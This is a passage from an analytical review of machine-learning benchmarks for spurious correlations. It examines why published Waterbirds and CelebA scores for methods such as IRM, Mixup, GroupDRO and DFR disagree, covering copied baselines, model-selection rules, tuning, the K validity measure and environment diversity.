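| Mixup, CelebA | 46.4 | 57.8 | +11.4 |
| ERM, Waterbirds | 63.7 | 69.1 | +5.4 |
| ERM, CelebA | 47.8 | 57.6 | +9.8 |
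| GroupDRO, Waterbirds | 90.6 | 78.6 | −12.0 |
| LISA, Waterbirds | 89.2 | 88.7 | −0.5 |

The studies report nearly the same Waterbirds scores for IRM and LISA, and their other differences go in both directions. A single factor that raises or lowers every score cannot explain this pattern.

### Copied scores

Han and colleagues reprinted the baselines in the UMIX paper from Yao and colleagues, so the 56.2% there for Mixup is not a second measurement. Mixup's 56.2% and IRM's 77.8% come from the same set of experiments, and the ERM score of 63.7% is older than those experiments.

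Copying a published score saves computation, but leaves out the conditions that produced it. On Waterbirds, UMIX leads Mixup by 33.8 points using the copied Mixup score, but would lead by 12.5 using SubpopBench's Mixup score.

Scores copied from different papers can follow different definitions of average accuracy. ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 97.0% in the comparison by Yao and colleagues but 84.1% in SubpopBench, by Yang and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, while Yang and colleagues count every test image equally. A model that is right on 99% of the images in the two common groups and 70% in the two rare ones would average 97.5% under the first definition and 84.5% under the second, because half of the test images belong to the rare groups.

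This probably also explains Mixup's oddly low average of 81.0% in the same comparison. A plain average of 81.0% over the test images is unremarkable for a model that scores 56.2% on its worst group.

The practice continues in Qiao and colleagues' 2025 reference table and, in 2026, in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* and *ProME*. The same number in several tables may therefore come from only one experiment.

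A score copied from SubpopBench also depends on which table it comes from. LISA scores 77.5% on Waterbirds in the main results, which assume that attribute labels are unavailable, and 88.7% in the table where attributes are known. In the main results, LISA and Mixup have identical scores and error bars on all twelve datasets, evidently because LISA reduces to Mixup without attributes.

### The two protocols

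| | Yao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | pretrained ResNet-50 | pretrained ResNet-50 |
| Group labels in training | IRM yes, Mixup no | IRM yes, Mixup no |
| Sampling | one batch per group for LISA, unclear for IRM and Mixup | random for Mixup, not stated for IRM |
| Longest training, Waterbirds | 300 epochs, batch size 16 | 5,000 steps, batch size 64 to 128 (67 to 133 epochs) |
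| Longest training, CelebA | 50 epochs, batch size 16 | 30,000 steps, batch size 64 to 128 (12 to 24 epochs) |
| Type of mixing | Mixup on Waterbirds, CutMix on CelebA | Mixup on both |
| Tuning budget | "cross-validation", number of trials not stated | 16 random trials per method |
| Selection rule for IRM | not stated | worst-group accuracy on the test set |
| Selection rule for Mixup | not stated | worst-class accuracy on the validation set |
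| Seeds | 3 | 3 |

Both studies use the same architecture, the same number of seeds and the standard splits, with all four groups present in training, so none of these explains the two contradictions. The remaining possible causes are sampling, training length, tuning and selection. Neither study reran the other's protocol with only one setting changed, so none of the four is a documented cause, but other experiments have measured how much some of them can matter.

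### Choosing the model

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the selection rule directly. They took models from many methods, recorded validation results throughout training, and let each rule choose a stopping point. They then compared the worst-group test accuracy at that point with the best that any stopping point would have given. The table shows the average loss in points:

| Dataset | Highest overall accuracy | Highest worst-class accuracy |
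|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Mean of these six | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean of all twelve datasets | 10.2 | 2.4 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Selecting models by it requires no attribute labels, but comes much closer to the best choice than selecting by overall accuracy. On CelebA, only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a model that misses many of them can still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. Blond men make up only 6% of the blond class, so errors on them barely affect worst-class accuracy, which may be why the selection rule loses 5.0 points on CelebA. On Waterbirds,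 the validation set has balanced backgrounds, so half of its waterbirds are on land and worst-class accuracy reflects accuracy on this rare group well.

These results agree with the losses that Idrissi and colleagues found when they chose settings by average accuracy. The selection rule is thus a documented cause of large score differences, including the one between V-REx's two scores on Colored MNIST.

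The model-selection rule cannot explain IRM's lower score on CelebA in SubpopBench. Yang and colleagues chose the IRM model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, which is the most favourable rule. A realistic rule would probably lower the 63.0% score and widen the gap.

Model selection could explain part of the difference for Mixup. SubpopBench's score hardly depends on the selection rule, since choosing by worst-group test accuracy gives 78.2% instead of 77.5%. If Yao and colleagues chose their Mixup model by average accuracy, that would typically lower the Waterbirds score by 7.2 points, about a third of the gap. The loss has a standard deviation of 11.7 points across models, so it could be much larger for a single model.

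### Tuning and balanced batches

Tuning can greatly change ERM's score on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues tuned it for the worst group and got 79.7%, which is 32 points higher than its score in the comparison by Yao and colleagues. That difference is more than twice the gap between the two IRM scores.

IRM may be harder to tune than ERM. In each of 16 trials, SubpopBench draws IRM's penalty weight from between 0.1 and 100,000, and the number of steps before the full penalty applies from between 1 and 10,000. It also varies the learning rate and batch size. This gives an average of fewer than three trials for each factor of ten in the penalty weight alone, so the search may have missed a good combination.

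Balanced batches are another possible explanation, and they fit the pattern of the IRM scores better. In SubpopBench, sampling the two classes equally raises worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. If Yao and colleagues balanced the classes in their IRM batches and Yang and colleagues did not, their scores should differ greatly on CelebA and barely on Waterbirds, as they do. Balancing all four groups should have helped on Waterbirds too, unless the network memorised the rare images. Settling the question would require documentation of how both IRM experiments sampled their batches.

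Regularisation probably explains the gap in GroupDRO's scores. SubpopBench's 78.6% on Waterbirds is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got without a strong weight penalty or early stopping. SubpopBench's published search ranges for image networks include the learning rate and batch size but not the weight penalty, so running more than its 16 trials would not have tested a stronger penalty.

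For Mixup, the strength of the blending may also differ. Yao and colleagues draw λ from Beta(2, 2) for LISA and presumably for Mixup as well, which gives one image more than 75% of the weight in 31% of the blends. Yang and colleagues use Beta(α, α) and give a range for α from 1 to 10,000, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. Half of the α values drawn would then exceed 100, where nearly every λ lies between 0.43 and 0.57. If this range is not a misprint (it excludes their own default of 0.2), many of their Mixup models were trained almost entirely on nearly even blends, which are harder to memorise. They also trained for at most 133 epochs, compared with up to 300 for Yao and colleagues. Both differences could have protected SubpopBench's Mixup from overfitting, but neither study tested them separately.

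### Pretraining and repeated runs

A network's starting weights can change its score by more than any method discussed so far. Yang and colleagues trained ERM and DFR on Waterbirds from eleven sets of pretrained weights. With group labels available for validation, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 39.6% to 82.7%. Both extremes came from the same vision transformer architecture, ViT-B. The lower score followed pretraining on 2.3 billion image-text pairs, and the higher one followed pretraining on 3.6 billion hashtag-labeled Instagram images. The images and the type of supervision also differed, so the amount of data alone does not explain the gap.

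DFR's scores varied less, from 75.5% to 90.2%, which makes sense if the pretrained features are adequate and the last layer is the main problem. Pretraining therefore affects both the scores and how much a method appears to gain over ERM.

This is unlikely to explain the two contradictions, because both studies started from a pretrained ResNet-50. However, the pretraining experiment in SubpopBench is a reason for caution about Mixup's lead in that study. In that experiment, ERM with a ResNet-50 and the usual ImageNet weights scored 76.5% when validation group labels were available and 67.0% when they were not. In the main experiments, the same network scored 69.1% ± 4.7 points, even with the model chosen on the test set. Choosing the model on the test set should not lower its score, so the difference between 76.5% and 69.1% must come from other variation between the runs. Mixup leads ERM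 by 8.4 points in SubpopBench's main table, but would lead by only one point if ERM had scored 76.5%.

### IRM ahead of GroupDRO

*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60.5% for IRM and 54.0% for GroupDRO. The comparison by Yao and colleagues found the more familiar order, with GroupDRO 15 points ahead of IRM.

The split is the official one, with 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. The network is very different from the usual ResNet-50:

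1. A frozen, pretrained model called FT-DINOSAUR divides each image into seven regions, or slots, which may contain an object, part of one, or background.
2. It describes each slot with 256 numbers, which gives 1,792 per image.
3. A small network with one hidden layer of 64 units learns to classify the image from these numbers. Only this network trains.

IRM and GroupDRO also use backgrounds inferred by Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, instead of the true attribute labels, and sample equally from the resulting groups. Feng and colleagues choose settings and stopping points by the sum of two validation scores, balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) and macro F1 (which also penalises false alarms in each class).

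The Waterbirds result, with three seeds per method, does not establish a reversal. The standard deviations are 8.9 points for IRM and 7.1 for GroupDRO, so the 6.5-point difference has a standard error of about 6.6 points. Average accuracy over the groups is nearly equal, at 75.3% and 75.6%.

IRM's lead is more convincing over all four datasets in the paper (Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++). With true environment labels, its mean worst-group accuracy is 61.3%, compared with 55.7% for GroupDRO. But the lead depends on how the network receives the image. When Qwen3-VL orders each image's slots by relevance to the task, both methods improve and the difference shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.6. The ordering adds information, because the small network can learn that the first slot usually shows the object. So IRM may have an advantage mainly when the features are hard to use.

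GroupDRO also ran without the adjustment for group size that Sagawa and colleagues recommend, and with a weight penalty of zero. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues varied the weight penalty and learning rate, but no setting of IRM, GroupDRO or DFR matched their method's average over the datasets. Poor tuning is therefore a less likely reason that these methods scored below theirs, but the ranking of IRM and GroupDRO remains uncertain.

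The selection rule probably lowered both methods' scores on CelebA, where IRM reached 55.9% and GroupDRO 56.3% despite balanced sampling. Suppose one model correctly classifies 90% of blond people and 90% of the others, while a second correctly classifies 80% and 97%. If 15% of the people in the validation set are blond, the first model scores 1.73 under the rule and the second 1.77, so the rule selects the second, which misclassifies twice as many blond people. In SubpopBench, stopping at the highest macro F1 lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points on CelebA but only 3.1 on Waterbirds.

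The cause is clearer for DFR, which reached 84.1% on CelebA but only 46.3% on Waterbirds, where other papers report about 90%. Feng and colleagues fitted the last layer on a fifth of the training set instead of the validation set. That fifth contains about 277 blond men in CelebA, but only about 11 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. *ProME* reports the same contrast between the two datasets.

Mixup scored 37.8% on Waterbirds in this experiment, far below its other two scores, but ERM scored only 37.1% with the same frozen features. On CelebA, Mixup and ERM differ by 0.2 points both here and in SubpopBench, although each method's score differs by about six points between the two experiments. A method's difference from ERM within one experiment can therefore be more reproducible than its score, although SubpopBench's Waterbirds result is an exception.

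### Errors in the labels

Wrong class labels limit what any method can score. If 5% of the test labels in a group are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95% on that group. Such errors probably do not explain the two contradictions, because both studies used the standard labels. However, wrong training labels may reduce the accuracy of a model that memorises them more than that of one that does not. Yang and colleagues say they did not examine the effect of mislabelling.

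Wrong environment labels can change the order of the methods. Feng and colleagues took the true environment labels of their training images and corrupted a growing share of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over their four datasets:

| Noise in the environment labels | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61.3 | 55.7 |
| 10% | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| 20% | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| 30% | 46.2 | 48.1 |
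| 40% | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 44.1 |

At the first step, IRM loses 7.0 points and GroupDRO loses 2.0, which removes most of IRM's lead. From 10% onwards, the differences are too small relative to the error bars to rank the two methods. Both methods score lower with labels inferred by Qwen3-VL than with the true labels, but IRM keeps most of its lead, at 57.6% to GroupDRO's 53.4%.

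## Why different benchmarks rank methods differently

Even when one team runs every method in the same way, the ranking changes from dataset to dataset. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) correlated the worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench across methods for each pair of datasets. Accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of animals, plants and objects in six settings such as grass or water, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores vary about equally on both datasets, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement can't be explained by one dataset having become too easy.

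Removing a single method can change these correlations substantially. Across nineteen methods with published SubpopBench scores, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is about −0.15, but without DFR it is +0.18. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.38, or 0.70 without MMD, an invariance method that scores 83.9% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. Rankings on NICO++ still predict rankings on Waterbirds poorly, but the two benchmarks do not rank methods in opposite orders. Correlations over few systems are unstable in other fields too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two agent-safety measures and found a rank correlation of −0.64 over seven models and +0.02 over eighteen.

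DFR's rank on NICO++ also depends on the labels it receives. When SubpopBench provides no attribute labels, DFR balances only the classes and is the best method on both datasets. With attribute labels, it has to balance 360 groups, some very small, which probably leaves too little data to fit the last layer.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that averaging over contradictory benchmarks is a mistake if some of them do not measure how well a method handles spurious correlations. They propose three tests:

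1. *ERM failure*: ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracies over the groups.
2. *Discriminative power*: different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over the methods.
3. *Convergent validity*: the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

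They reran 22 methods with SubpopBench's code and tuning budget. Group labels were available throughout, and worst-group validation accuracy decided which settings to use.

They also built two new datasets as controls. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so it should behave like the original. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but the attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier on pretrained features could not predict the region better than chance, so a model can hardly use it as a shortcut.

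### K, a measure of how much the spurious correlation matters

The test for convergent validity requires a definition of "similar". A common way to describe a spurious correlation is the mutual information between label and attribute, which measures how much one reveals about the other. But it depends only on the labels. If someone replaced every Waterbirds background with noise, the mutual information would stay the same, although no model could use the background any more. Bell and colleagues want a measure that also reflects how easily a model can learn the attribute and how easily it can learn the intended feature. They define

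K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

where X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group, M_ERM is a model trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same model trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They call K a Bayes factor, though it compares two trained models and does not average over possible parameters as a Bayes factor normally does.

Suppose the worst group has four test images, all of waterbirds on land, and the models assign these probabilities to the correct label:

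| Image | ERM | Reweighted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The group's likelihood is the product of the four probabilities, so the likelihood ratio is 8 × 3 × 4 × 1 = 96 and K = ln 96 = 4.56, an average of 1.14 per image. A group of eight images with the same pattern would have a K of 9.13 but the same average.

Bell and colleagues do not state whether they add or average the log ratios. Their formula, read literally, is a sum, but their reported values make sense only as averages. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and 642 test images of waterbirds on land. If 1.32 were the sum over these images, the typical ratio would be 1.002, and the two models would be nearly identical. If it is an average of natural logs, reweighting typically multiplies the probability of the correct label by 3.7.

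K also depends on confidence. If we add a fifth image that both models misclassify, with probabilities of 0.01 for ERM and 0.4 for the reweighted model, the average rises to 1.65, even though the models have the same accuracy on that image.

### The verdicts

| Benchmark | K | ERM's spread over groups (points) | Best method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | DFR | passes |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | CBLoss | passes |
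| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | LISA | passes |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | reweighting | passes |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | GroupDRO | passes |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | LISA | passes |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | GroupDRO | fails convergent validity |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | resampling | passes |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | CRT | fails all three tests |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | GroupDRO | fails convergent validity |
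| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | focal loss | passes |

(CBLoss is a form of reweighting, resampling draws equally from every group, and CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently.)

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K and fitted a straight line. For each unit of difference in K, the correlation falls by 0.41 for Waterbirds and Citybirds, 0.34 for CelebA, 0.30 for CivilComments and 0.15 for MetaShift. The slope is practically zero for ImageNetBG, Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI. Bell and colleagues don't state a cut-off for any of their tests. On discriminative power, for example, MetaShift passes with a standard deviation of 2.95 points and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

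ImageNetBG tests whether a classifier of ImageNet photographs relies on backgrounds, but SubpopBench has no background labels for it, so every method uses the classes as groups. The classes are equally large, so all the weights are equal and the "reweighted" model is just another ERM model. K therefore has to be close to zero on this dataset, however misleading the backgrounds are.

The judgment on MultiNLI has a different weakness. K is specific to a model, and Bell and colleagues state that values from ResNet-50 and the language model BERT are not comparable, which is why they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks, so any pass/fail threshold for them has to rely on comparisons with image benchmarks. Because those comparisons are not valid, there is no sound basis for passing one and failing the other.

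### Checks on K and what they leave open

K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose on Waterbirds and CelebA as they strengthened the correlation between label and attribute. On Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds. Plain grey backgrounds had the same effect as pure noise. Citybirds had the same K as Waterbirds, while Animals vs. Plants had a much lower K despite identical group sizes. Errors in the attribute annotations made K less able to detect the correlation.

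A more basic objection is that using K to explain the rankings is partly circular. K is large when a reweighted model beats ERM on the worst group, so reweighting and its relatives will usually rank above ERM on benchmarks with a large K, and two such benchmarks will tend to agree whatever else they measure. Bell and colleagues checked whether the choice of reweighting matters by computing K with GroupDRO instead, and the two versions correlated at 0.97. They also varied the learning rate and batch size, and the new values always correlated above 0.9 with the originals, though the batch-size check left out NICO++ and Dollar Street because training became unstable. K is therefore a stable measurement, but the circularity remains because GroupDRO also works by changing the weights of groups.

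A high overall correlation can also hide an exception. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, GroupDRO beat ERM but fixed group weights did not. K could well be positive there if it were computed with GroupDRO. The K of −0.15 would then reflect the failure of one method rather than the absence of a harmful correlation.

K can also mislead when a group is missing from training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, reweighting's lead over ERM shrank by more than half when the correlation between bird type and background became perfect. K would probably fall too, even though the background had become more misleading. Some groups in NICO++ have no training images, which may partly explain its negative K.

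There are few benchmarks, and one is a deliberate copy of another. Citybirds and Waterbirds have the same values of K and very similar images, so their agreement contributes to the steep slopes that make both look valid. More generally, two benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw, and a benchmark that tests an unusual but real problem may agree with none of the others.

A benchmark should also produce similar rankings when someone else runs it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies similar validity tests to 56 AI benchmarks, compared its model rankings with those from an earlier evaluation. The mean rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four where the answer format affected scoring. In the subpopulation-shift experiments, DFR leads on Waterbirds in SubpopBench's scores, but LISA led when Bell and colleagues reran the methods.

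No study seems to have directly replicated their analysis. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reruns correction methods, not tests of benchmarks. A 2026 conference paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, tests benchmarks without relying on agreement between them. It derives conditions under which a shift reveals that a model uses spurious features. When these conditions hold, higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. In most of the leading datasets it audits, the two accuracies still rise together, which suggests that these datasets are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations. This finding supports the general concern about validity, but not the verdicts based on K.

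### Which methods held up

Bell and colleagues compared methods on their median worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks and on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of each method's scores. CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO, which all change the balance of the training data or the loss, combined a high median with a small spread. Their scores still depended on the benchmark, and K explained a large part of the remaining variation.

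Neither Mixup nor the invariance methods belong to this group, and none of them came first on any of the eleven benchmarks. LISA, which does use group labels, came first on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. It led only narrowly on Colored MNIST, with 71.1% compared with 71.0% for resampling and 70.8% for GroupDRO.

SubpopBench's scores suggest why K matters for these comparisons. On CelebA, where K is highest, GroupDRO gains 26.4 points over ERM and IRM gains 0.4, while Mixup loses 4.8. On NICO++, where K is lowest, Mixup gains 5.1 points over ERM, IRM 2.4 and GroupDRO 0.2. Balancing helps most where an unbalanced model relies on a shortcut, while a general method for reducing overfitting can be more useful when the errors have another cause. This resembles OoD-Bench's distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift, but K measures the effect on a trained model rather than the change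 in the data.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues use K to choose a method for a new dataset. They compute the dataset's K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and choose the method that performs best on that benchmark. They tested this procedure by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset. They also tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, with 42 kinds of object as classes and geographic regions as groups. They compared the procedure with always using GroupDRO, which has the best average over all benchmarks, and with always using resampling, which has the best average over the valid ones.

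| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark and its best method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | CheXpert: CBLoss | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | Citybirds: reweighting | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | Waterbirds: LISA | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | Waterbirds: LISA | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | Colored MNIST: LISA | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | MetaShift: resampling | 35.6 |
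| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | Citybirds: reweighting | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++: focal loss | 59.25 |
| Mean | 71.5 | 72.3 | | 71.8 |

Bell and colleagues count five wins for the recipe across eight datasets, but the one on NICO++ is a tie because the recipe selects resampling there. Always using resampling gives a slightly higher average over the eight datasets, but only because the recipe trails it by 7.7 points on MetaShift. Without MetaShift, the recipe leads by about half a point on average.

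The MetaShift result shows that the benchmarks are sparse across the range of K. MetaShift's K of 0.18 is 0.62 away from Colored MNIST's and 0.65 away from NICO++'s, so a slight change in any of the three values could have led to focal loss instead of LISA. The benchmark closest to CelebA is more than one unit away in K.

The gain on Dollar Street is only 0.6 points over GroupDRO, and the comparison includes no ERM score. The choice of focal loss is also fragile. On NICO++, focal loss scored 37.78%, resampling 35.56% and GroupDRO 33.33%. Three runs would give exactly these averages if each run scored either 1/3 or 2/5, with two runs at 2/5 for focal loss, one for resampling and none for GroupDRO. Focal loss would then rank first because of a single run. Such simple fractions also suggest that the worst group contains very few test images. In SubpopBench's own scores, focal loss was slightly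 below ERM on NICO++.

Dollar Street has a low K, so the spurious correlation is probably not what makes it difficult. Bell and colleagues ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right tool for such a dataset. K may be more useful as a check before comparing mitigation methods, since a value near zero is a reason to look for another cause of the difficulty.

### When the environments contain enough information

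K describes how much a model gains from group weights, but invariance methods depend on differences between environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses when those differences are sufficient. Its main model has d features, and a k-dimensional invariant part of them determines the label in the same way in every environment. In environment e, the spurious features equal μ_e times the label plus noise. The diversity γ measures how much the average of the spurious features, given the invariant ones, differs between environments.

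If μ_e is the same in every environment, all environments have the same distribution, and comparing them reveals nothing even with unlimited data. If they do differ, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling their diversity cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

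This formula applies only if the environments vary in every spurious direction, because a large γ for one feature does not help detect another that never changes. The condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, much like the requirement Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for IRM. In their synthetic experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments by default. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because the condition would require 17 environments. Even so, the share of invariant features correctly identified rose from 20% to 100% as γ went from 0.1 to 0.6, as expected.

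Even with enough data, finding the invariant direction may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct tasks, some with only two environments, in which an exhaustive search over possible directions finds the invariant one from a moderate number of examples. They prove that no efficient algorithm can do the same if a certain sparse-signal problem is hard. They assume this hardness rather than derive it from an established result, and the proof concerns specially constructed tasks, not typical datasets. On synthetic data designed with many misleading features, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

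They also compared ERM and IRM on three familiar datasets under "low" and "high" diversity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | ERM, low | IRM, low | ERM, high | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54 | 61 | 76 | 84 |
| CelebA | 76 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 74 | 84 | 86 |

ERM and IRM both improve with diversity, but on CelebA and Waterbirds the change in diversity is also a change in the spurious correlation. All environments share a strong spurious correlation in the low-diversity setting, and this shared correlation is gone in the high-diversity setting. ERM improves because the shortcut no longer works in training. IRM's lead over ERM shrinks from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds, although more informative environments should have helped IRM in particular. GroupDRO scores higher than IRM in all four of these settings.

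Colored MNIST is a better test because Zhou and colleagues varied how much the colour correlation differs between the training environments. IRM's lead over ERM hardly changes, from 7 points when the correlation is the same in every environment to 8 points when it differs. The 7-point lead is also unexpected, since identical correlations should give IRM no information about which feature is invariant, so some of its advantage must come from another effect of the training procedure.

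For a new dataset, Zhou and colleagues suggest first training an ERM model and measuring how much the correlation between each learned feature and the label varies across environments. If the median variation is small, they recommend collecting data from more diverse environments before collecting more from the same ones. On Waterbirds, the median was 0.22 in the low-diversity setting and 0.42 in the high-diversity setting. They present the procedure as a rule of thumb, and it has the same problem as the Waterbirds experiment, where accuracy was better when the median was higher, but the shared spurious correlation had also changed.
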